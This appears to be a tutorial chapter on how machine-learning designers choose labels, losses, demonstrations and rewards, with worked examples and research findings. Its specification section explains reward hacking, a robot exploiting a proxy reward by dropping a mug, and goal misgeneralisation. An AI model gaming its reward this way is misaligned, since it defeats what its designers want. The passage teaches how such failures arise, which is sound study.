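# Choosing learning objectives and reward signals in machine learning

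## What a training objective is and where its signal comes from

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting a model's parameters. Programmers use machine learning when they cannot write down the rule they want a program to follow. For example, nobody has a usable written rule for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, so the programmer supplies an adjustable formula, some data, and a number that measures how well the formula is doing. A training procedure then adjusts the formula until the number improves. Because only that number guides the adjustments, if the designer cared about something it doesn't measure, the trained system will have it only by luck.

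Much of the work of designing a machine learning system goes into choosing its training objective, and the choice depends on what the designer has available. That might be human-written answers, recordings of people doing the task, a large amount of raw data, or only a way to score attempts.

### A model, a loss and one gradient step

A model is a formula that turns an input into an output. Its parameters are the numbers in the formula that training can change. A simple model has one parameter, w, and predicts ŷ = w·x. If x is the length of a taxi ride in kilometres and ŷ is the predicted fare in euros, then w is a guess at the price per kilometre. Suppose the training data contain one ride, which was 2 kilometres long and cost 6 euros. With an initial guess of w = 1, the model predicts a fare of 2 euros.

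A loss turns the size of that mistake into a number for training to lower. The usual loss for numerical predictions is the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the true value. The ½ makes no real difference; *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, includes it because it cancels when one takes the derivative. In this example, the loss is ½(2 − 6)² = 8. Since the ride and its fare are fixed, the loss depends only on w.

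The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For this model it is (ŷ − y)·x = (2 − 6)·2 = −8. It is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small number called the step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.60 euros and the loss falls from 8 to 2.88. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04, and further steps bring w closer to 3.

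According to lecture slides from the University of Central Florida, small step sizes make training slow, and large ones may overshoot or even diverge. The taxi model shows both problems. With a step size of 0.001, the prediction is still about 2.70 euros off after a hundred steps. With 0.6, w jumps to 5.8, then to −0.92, and each prediction is worse than the one before. Large networks are trained with the same procedure, but the gradient has one entry for each of millions or billions of parameters and is usually computed on a small random batch of examples at a time.

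A training objective goes by several names. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent, except that designers want a reward to be high and the others to be low.

### From training data to new cases

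At w = 3, the taxi model has zero loss on the training ride and predicts 30 euros for a ride of 10 kilometres. If the real tariff is 4 euros to start and 1 euro per kilometre, the training ride still costs 6 euros, but the 10-kilometre ride costs 14, so the model's prediction is 16 euros too high.

Generalisation is the ability to do well on cases outside the training data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates it with two students preparing for an exam. The first memorises the answers to past papers, while the second has a poor memory and learns the patterns behind them. If the exam reuses old questions, the first student scores 100% and the second perhaps 90%. If the questions are new, the second may still get 90%, but the first may be unable to answer them.

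The training error is the average loss over the training examples, and the generalisation error is the average loss over an endless stream of new ones. Nobody can compute the generalisation error exactly, so practitioners estimate it by measuring the loss on examples set aside before training. The estimate is good only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples and the designer has not consulted the reserved examples so often that the design has begun to fit them.

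Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a low training error proves little about how a network will perform on new data. They trained Inception, an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings, which took only modestly longer. The network again matched 100% of the training labels, which it could only have memorised, but classified just 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing would give.

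The training scores don't distinguish these two networks, so they can't explain why the one trained on true labels generalises when it evidently had room to memorise everything. Standard methods for discouraging memorisation explain only a small part of this. Random cropping and a penalty on large parameters raised the test score to 89.05%, but the network did well without them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the traditional measures of a model's complexity could not explain their results. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees that new theory is needed. He argues that a very flexible model generalises if it also has a soft preference for simpler solutions among those that fit the data, and that long-standing mathematical frameworks can describe this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) traces such preferences to the optimisation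 procedure and to design choices like the network's width and depth. It also notes that a model that fits its training data perfectly can make excellent, mediocre or disastrous predictions on other data.

Choosing an objective does not fully determine what a model learns, because many different functions reach the same training loss. The architecture, the optimiser and the spread of the training data determine which of these functions it learns, usually without anyone deciding it.

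### Labels, unlabelled data and reward

If a language model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney", three kinds of signal could correct it.

A label is the right answer to a question, attached by someone who knows it, such as "Canberra" for "What is the capital of Australia?" The label does not depend on the model's answer, and the gradient can move the model directly towards it. Training on labels is called supervised learning. A demonstration, which is a recorded example of someone doing the task, works in much the same way, except that the model copies a whole sequence of steps instead of one answer.

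Unlabelled data come without answers, so the designer makes a task out of them by hiding one part and training the model to predict it from the rest. A language model in pretraining predicts the next word in large amounts of text. If the text reads "the capital of Australia is Canberra", the target for the last word is "Canberra". "Sydney" becomes the target if another page has that word instead, because the data contain what people wrote without marking whether it was true.

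A reward is a score for what the model did. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", a reward of 0 rules out that answer but doesn't identify which of Melbourne, Perth and Canberra is correct. A graded score is even harder to interpret, because an essay that scores 0.6 may be the best the model could have written or nearly the worst. Since the reward doesn't contain a better answer, the model has to find one by trying alternatives, including some that look worse at the time.

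Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains on reward. A robot that has to move a mug across a kitchen illustrates its main terms. The robot is the agent, and each command to its motors is an action. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that it uses to choose the next action. The environment is everything the robot acts on and receives observations from, including the table, the mug, and any camera and software that compute the score. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start until the mug is down or time runs out. A reward is a number that arrives after an action or at the end of the episode, and training aims for a large total over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the field as one of sequential decisions with delayed consequences. The delay makes learning harder because, if the mug breaks in the last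 second, a single low score at the end isn't enough to determine which of several hundred motor commands was to blame.

By a crude count, demonstrations give a learner much more information than rewards do. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The reward carries less when the outcome is predictable, about 0.08 bits if one attempt in a hundred succeeds and none if every attempt fails. A longer attempt doesn't raise the one-bit limit. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models for long reasoning tasks, contrasts this with distillation, in which a teacher model supplies a signal at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the learner's output, so the supervision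 grows with the length of the text. The paper credits such methods with matching reward-based training in 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps.

Counting tokens overstates how much a model learns from a dense signal. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that two positions in a text may call for nearly the same parameter update, in which case the later one teaches almost nothing new, and that some updates reflect accidents of one particular text. Similarly, Morris and colleagues argue that a demonstration such as a worked solution mixes the reasoning that matters with the author's phrasing, layout and habits, and the model has to learn all of it because nothing marks which parts matter. A reward carries little information, but over many attempts it separates useful features from incidental ones, because the features that lead to success are associated with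 high scores and the effects of the rest average out.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on school-level maths word problems while letting only a few parameters change. The model scored 76% before training. With 13 trainable parameters, training with reward raised its score to 91%, and training on demonstrations raised it to 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. These small updates were enough for the model to learn well from reward, but not from demonstrations.

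Reward seems to be good at drawing out an ability that a model nearly has. The result with 13 trained parameters does not show that reward can teach mathematics through so few numbers, because the model could already solve three in four problems, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar ones. In the paper's other set-up, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% before this training, and training 13 parameters raises the score only to 91.8%. A model that never succeeds gets a reward of zero every time, so it has nothing to learn from.

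### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Rudner and Toner observe that the usual way of building machine learning systems forces designers to write down a simplified proxy for what they want. For example, classifying a given set of images correctly is a proxy for classifying any image correctly, and predicting the next word is a surprisingly good proxy for giving a sensible response. They distinguish three levels of specification to describe where a proxy can go wrong, using the mug-moving robot as their example.

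The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the objective that matches the designer's wishes completely. It is hypothetical because putting the wishes into words leaves things out. For the robot, the designer might write that it should move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. This omits keeping the coffee in the mug, which the designer surely wants but may not think of until the robot spills it.

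The design specification is what the designer actually builds into the system. Rudner and Toner's example is a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This falls short of the ideal specification because it uses distance from other objects as a proxy for not breaking them and has no term for keeping the mug intact. A robot that drops the mug from a height onto the right spot, quickly and well away from the plates, incurs no penalty. Scoring well by means of such a gap is called reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) liken to a student copying homework to get the right answers.

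The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system is deployed. Suppose the designer has added penalties for breakage and spills, and the score now agrees with the wish in every training episode. But all the training took place in one kitchen, where the mug's destination was always next to the sink. In a new kitchen the owner wants the mug on a shelf, and the robot carries it smoothly to the sink. This is another tie between functions, because "take it where the owner wants" and "take it to the sink" earned identical rewards in training. DeepMind (2022) calls such cases goal misgeneralisation and stresses that they can occur even when the specification is correct.

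Observing a failure does not always reveal its cause. Fixing the dropped mug requires a better reward, and fixing the trip to the sink requires more varied training. A robot that merely fumbles may need neither, since Rudner and Toner note that even simple objectives are hard to learn when they take many decisions to reach.

The same gaps appear in systems trained without a reward. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates. It trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired, so the design specification was similarity to those people, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers took several months to discover this. Developers usually notice in the laboratory when a robot exploits a simulator bug, but a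 proxy that is slightly wrong about people may pass every test they thought to run.

### The order of decisions

This suggests starting with signals that contain the desired output. If people can give the right answer for each case, labels are usually enough, and the remaining work is to choose a loss and check the labels. If people can perform the task more easily than they can describe it, they can record demonstrations, though, as Rudner and Toner point out, they can't demonstrate a task that no human can do. When raw data are plentiful, training on a well-chosen prediction task can give a model broad competence before anyone labels any data.

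Reward suits the tasks these other signals don't cover, where a person or a program can recognise a good result but nobody can supply one in advance. Developers of language models often pretrain on text, then train on demonstrations, and then train on reward, because by that stage the model succeeds often enough to learn from the reward. However, a reward carries little information, and the agent may find unintended ways to increase it. The last step is therefore to test both whether the agent is exploiting the reward and what the trained system has learned to pursue. The robot that heads for the sink, for example, did not exploit its reward, and only a test in a second kitchen would have revealed what it had learned.

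## Choosing labels and a loss for supervised learning

The designer of a supervised model has to choose what the labels record and how heavily the loss counts each kind of error. A mistake in the labels is usually harder to notice than one in the loss, because every later score compares the model with those same labels.

### Health-care cost as a label for health need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used example at a large academic hospital. Outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm closely,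 but this team had its inputs, predictions and training objective, as well as the patients' later health records.

The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of health need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

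The main sample contained 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs were consistent with the diagnoses and showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

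The algorithm predicted cost with little racial bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were $1,801 per year lower for Black patients than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to a clinic, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, and a more accurate model of cost would not have helped.

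The team then trained three new models on two thirds of the data, each with a different label but otherwise in the same way, and tested them on the rest. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows the group's share of each outcome and the percentage of the group who were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
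|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a designer comparing only accuracy could have justified any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last label as with the first. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw of patients with the same scores.

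The team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Relabelling worked well here because the records already contained a better label. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, though, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The team also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%, far above the share any retrained model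 achieved. But the simulation used the patients' actual conditions in the coming year, which nobody knows in advance.

Amazon's résumé tool had a similar fault. Its training data recorded whom the company had hired, which depended on recruiters' judgments as well as on the candidates. Rudner and Toner add that it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. A better label would have been harder to find than in the hospital case. Supervisors' ratings are an obvious option, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that racial and gender biases affect those too, and there are no ratings for applicants the company turned down.

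### How the loss determines the prediction

The average loss over the training examples, which the previous section called the training error, is also known as the empirical risk. For a model f, a loss ℓ and n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it is

R(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Changing ℓ can change the best prediction even if the data and the model stay the same.

Suppose a bus is on time on two days and 10 minutes late on the third. A model with no other information must predict one delay, c, for all three days. The squared errors add up to 2c² + (10 − c)². The derivative is 6c − 20, which is zero at c ≈ 3.33, the mean delay. For c between 0 and 10, the absolute errors add up to 2c + (10 − c) = 10 + c, which is smallest at c = 0, the median delay.

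Which prediction is better depends on its use. Over 300 such days, the mean gives the correct total delay of 1,000 minutes, while the median gives a total of zero. But the median is exactly right on two days out of three, while the mean is never exactly right.

Other losses have less obvious effects. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), squared error is the most popular loss in academia, but businesses also widely use the absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the true value. Suppose a shop's customers are equally likely to want 5 or 10 units. A forecast of 5 has an expected percentage error of 25%, a forecast of 7.5 has 37.5%, and a forecast of 10 has 50%. A model trained on this loss would learn to forecast 5, and a shop that stocked 5 units would have too few half the time.

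*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) recommends that anyone who sets a forecasting task state either the loss or the quantity they want, such as the mean. Otherwise a forecaster may report the mean and score badly because the evaluator measures absolute error. The same mismatch arises when engineers train a model with one loss and their colleagues judge it by another.

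### Probabilities and the costs of errors

Many models output a probability, such as a 70% chance that a patient has a disease. A loss for probabilistic forecasts is called a scoring rule. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss (the average over many such cases), and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) calls the general form of this requirement consistency and describes it as the key idea behind scoring forecasts.

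Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is strictly proper. If a model reports a probability q, its loss is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

L(q) = −p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). This is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. For example, if p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.69, and reporting 0.99 gives 1.39, because the loss is very large in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

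Absolute error is not a proper loss for probabilities. If an event has probability p and the model reports q, the expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7, this is 0.42 at the honest report of q = 0.7 but 0.3 at q = 1, so a model trained on this loss would learn to report certainty. Counting only right and wrong answers similarly rewards guessing.

These results concern the expected loss, but training uses a finite set of examples. A network that can memorise every label minimises its training loss by giving each one a probability close to 1, even if the outcomes were partly due to chance. Designers therefore need to check on held-out examples that events the network gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

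A probability doesn't determine what anyone should do. Suppose a clinic can send a patient for a further test, and missing the disease costs nine times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing, testing has an expected cost of (1 − p) · 1 and doing nothing has an expected cost of p · 9. Testing is cheaper when 1 − p < 9p, which means when p is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is

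cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

At a probability of 0.2, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for testing. The common threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors have the same loss.

The designer can also account for the greater harm of missed cases during training by multiplying the loss on patients with the disease by nine. The expected loss is then lowest at q = 9p/(9p + 1 − p), which equals 0.5 when p is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, this model would ideally make the same decisions as an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.1, but its output is no longer the probability of disease. It is usually simpler to train with ordinary cross-entropy and account for the harm of each error when setting the threshold, because the clinic can then change the threshold without retraining the model. Weighting can still help when a model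 is too simple to fit all the cases well, because it reduces the most harmful errors while allowing more of the others.

Weighting some errors more heavily than others can't fix a poor label. If the hospital had lowered the threshold on its cost predictions, it would have admitted more patients but still ranked them in the wrong order.

### Equal test scores from different rules

Even with a good label and a suitable loss, a model may learn a rule that the designer did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance dropped to random guessing when position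 no longer depended on shape, because it had learned to classify the images by position.

At least three rules fit the training images: one based on shape, one on location and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. We cannot tell these rules apart with the usual test set, because it is a random sample of the same data and contains the same coincidences.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition. In one real case that Geirhos and colleagues describe, a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital,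 partly from a metal token on the scan, and could predict reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Some shortcuts improve the test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the test set. In other cases, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure could return many models with similar test scores that behave differently elsewhere.

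Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines details like the starting values of the parameters. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The researchers found the same pattern in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, whose results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

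More recent systems have the same problem. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, studied models that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images, which could be a cheaper alternative to laboratory tests. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, according to the University of Warwick's announcement, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. Mutations in a gene called BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can predict the mutation by detecting the instability. This shortcut doesn't work among patients who all have the instability. When the researchers tested models within such subgroups, accuracy fell substantially.

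They also compared the models with a simple baseline, tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. On some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, but grade alone scored around 75%, so the models improved on it by only about five percentage points.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, found a related problem in evaluations of large general-purpose models. It tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks and reported that systems such as GPT-5 often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image a question was about. Their scores on those questions therefore aren't evidence that they read medical images well.

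More varied data can remove a shortcut if it breaks the coincidence the shortcut relies on. Images with both stars and moons in every corner would rule out the location rule, but more images with the shapes in their original corners would not. Even with the varied images, the network could still classify the shapes by counting white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts. They also mention that a convolutional network could not have used the location rule, even without new data, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image.

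D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with 30 copies of a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The average score on pixelated images rose from 19.7% to 55.5%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. On low-contrast images, however, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones, so the larger model's behaviour on unusual images still depended partly on the random seed.

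Designers therefore need tests that separate the intended rule from likely shortcuts. They can score subgroups separately, use data from another source, or change one detail that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does. Testing on outside data seems to be uncommon in medicine. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that only 6% to 13% of papers on AI in medical imaging include such testing, and cites a review in which 81% of studies found that performance declined on outside data.

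A model can score lower on new data without having used a shortcut, because the new data may contain a different proportion of each class, which can make a previously good threshold a poor one. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and real news, separates this effect from a real loss of ability to tell the classes apart. Adjusting the threshold may fix a drop caused by class proportions, but a real loss of ability requires different training.

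### What labels leave out

Labels can't provide answers that nobody has. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses learns their mistakes along with their skill, and disagreeing with a mistaken doctor lowers its test score. Sometimes the designer can wait for a better answer, such as a biopsy result or the patient's condition a year later. Waiting doesn't help when no later event will settle the question or when people need the answer sooner.

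Earlier decisions also leave some cases without labels. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to some people it normally refuses and accept the losses, because more records of its usual borrowers won't provide the missing labels.

The most basic omission is the effect of acting on a prediction. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of going to hospital with or without the care programme, and another has a 40% chance without it and a 10% chance with it. A perfect predictor of hospital admissions ranks the first patient higher, but the programme lowers only the second patient's risk. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Predicting health instead of cost still relies on that assumption. Labelling patients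 by benefit would require knowing what happens to the same patient both with and without the programme, which nobody can observe.

A randomised trial can estimate the average benefit for groups of patients. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends causal models, which represent how one variable affects another and so let a designer work out the effects of a decision. In the paper's example, a scholarship lets a single parent work less and study more, which raises their grades and their chance of getting into law school. Predicting a single short-term outcome would miss most of these effects. But many causal models can fit the same data, so the designer also needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them.

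Acting on predictions can also change later data. If a care programme keeps its patients healthy, their records will look like those of people who never needed it, and a model retrained on those records may stop selecting similar people. The effect is more immediate when each output affects the next input, as when a model trained to copy a person's steering drives a car.

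## Training on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour

A designer who wants a car to drive like a particular person can record that person driving. The recording provides thousands of pairs, each with a situation (the camera image) and an action (the steering angle). Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on such pairs, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label.

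Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same method to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the loss is

−[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})],

where π is the probability the model gives each token after the text to the right of the bar. This is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, added up over the answer. During training, the model always predicts the next token of the demonstrator's text, even where it would have written something else. In use, it has to continue its own text.

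### Why errors compound

Suppose a model trained to copy a human driver makes an error in 1% of the situations in the recordings. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. The errors matter mainly because each one changes what the model sees next. If the car drifts towards the kerb and the human driver never did, no recording shows how to steer back, and the error rate there may be far above 1%. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain only situations the human driver got into.

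Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the demonstrator's situations. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε.

To see where the square comes from, suppose the learner never recovers from its first error, so every step from then on costs 1. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1, and the chance of this is at most ε. Summing over all steps gives at most ε(T + … + 2 + 1), which is εT(T + 1)/2. With an error rate of 0.1%, the total is at most about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200. The bound is roughly twice as high because the errors may be concentrated at the start, where each one affects nearly every step of the task.

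This is a worst case, and many tasks are more forgiving, but it does occur in practice. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a model to copy a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart could fall. Training on more laps from the same person did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries.

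### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary cloning and then repeats a cycle. The learner drives, the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the designer adds these pairs to the data and retrains on the full set. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, so that a poor learner doesn't spend whole episodes in situations a better one would never reach.

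For DAgger, the bound becomes

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate that the best available policy achieves over the situations collected in all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert can always bring the car back to its lane within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is, so the bound grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

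DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never fell after fifteen. Ross and colleagues also tested the method on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger collected examples of Mario standing next to an obstacle, and the learner eventually got unstuck.

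DAgger requires an expert to remain available during training, and an unfinished policy has to act. Letting the policy act is easy in a game, but on a real road a safety driver would have to intervene.

### On-policy distillation for language models

A language model also creates its own later inputs, since each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues. Ordinary distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers, has the same weakness as cloning because the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this in a similar way to DAgger. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token.

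In the common version, the feedback on a token is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05 after the same text, the feedback is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the feedback is about +0.5. On average, this reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

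*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a student model was asked how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. The feedback therefore reflects what the teacher would have written next, which is not always correct.

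The article also cites the Qwen3 developers' results for their family of open models. After ordinary distillation, a student scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own test, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a student's score from 60% to 70%, with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computation than further SFT would need. The saving is uncertain because the SFT figure was extrapolated from 400,000 training prompts to about two million.

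Developers have adopted the method quickly. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers. But developers have to train the teachers first, often with reinforcement learning. When Thinking Machines trained a model with reward and then distilled it into a copy of the original model, the copy matched its performance in fewer than 10 steps, while the reward training had taken 70. Distillation was faster because the reward training had already found a good strategy.

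### The demonstrator's ability, reasons and knowledge

The loss in behavioural cloning is lowest when the model acts exactly like the demonstrator, so training does not favour doing better. Designers can improve performance somewhat by keeping only the best attempts or combining demonstrators with different weaknesses. They can also infer a reward from the demonstrations and train on that.

Poor demonstrations can make a model worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different sets of solutions to the same 20,000 mathematics questions. Short solutions from a stronger model, checked by a program, raised its score on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 77.8% to 82.4%. Human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps, lowered that score to 74.8% and its score on programming problems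 from 37.5% to 20.4%.

Demonstrations with wrong final answers can still be useful. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers to 39,000 correct ones, and the model did better on unfamiliar tasks. They suggest that the failed attempts still contained many correct steps.

Demonstrations also show what someone did but not why. In recordings of city driving, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, so a model can predict the driver's next action well by repeating the last one. Such a model may stop at a red light and never start again. This is called causal confusion: the model relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. This kind of shortcut is more harmful here than in a classifier because the model's actions affect its later inputs.

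A model may also ignore a real cause that never varied in the demonstrations. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with prompts that always called the moves up, down, left and right. When a new prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4, a Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. It still solved 93% of the puzzles when the researchers scored its answers to the renamed prompt by the old names, so it had evidently learned to ignore the instructions. Training with randomly chosen names for the moves raised its success rate under the new names to between 84% and 92%.

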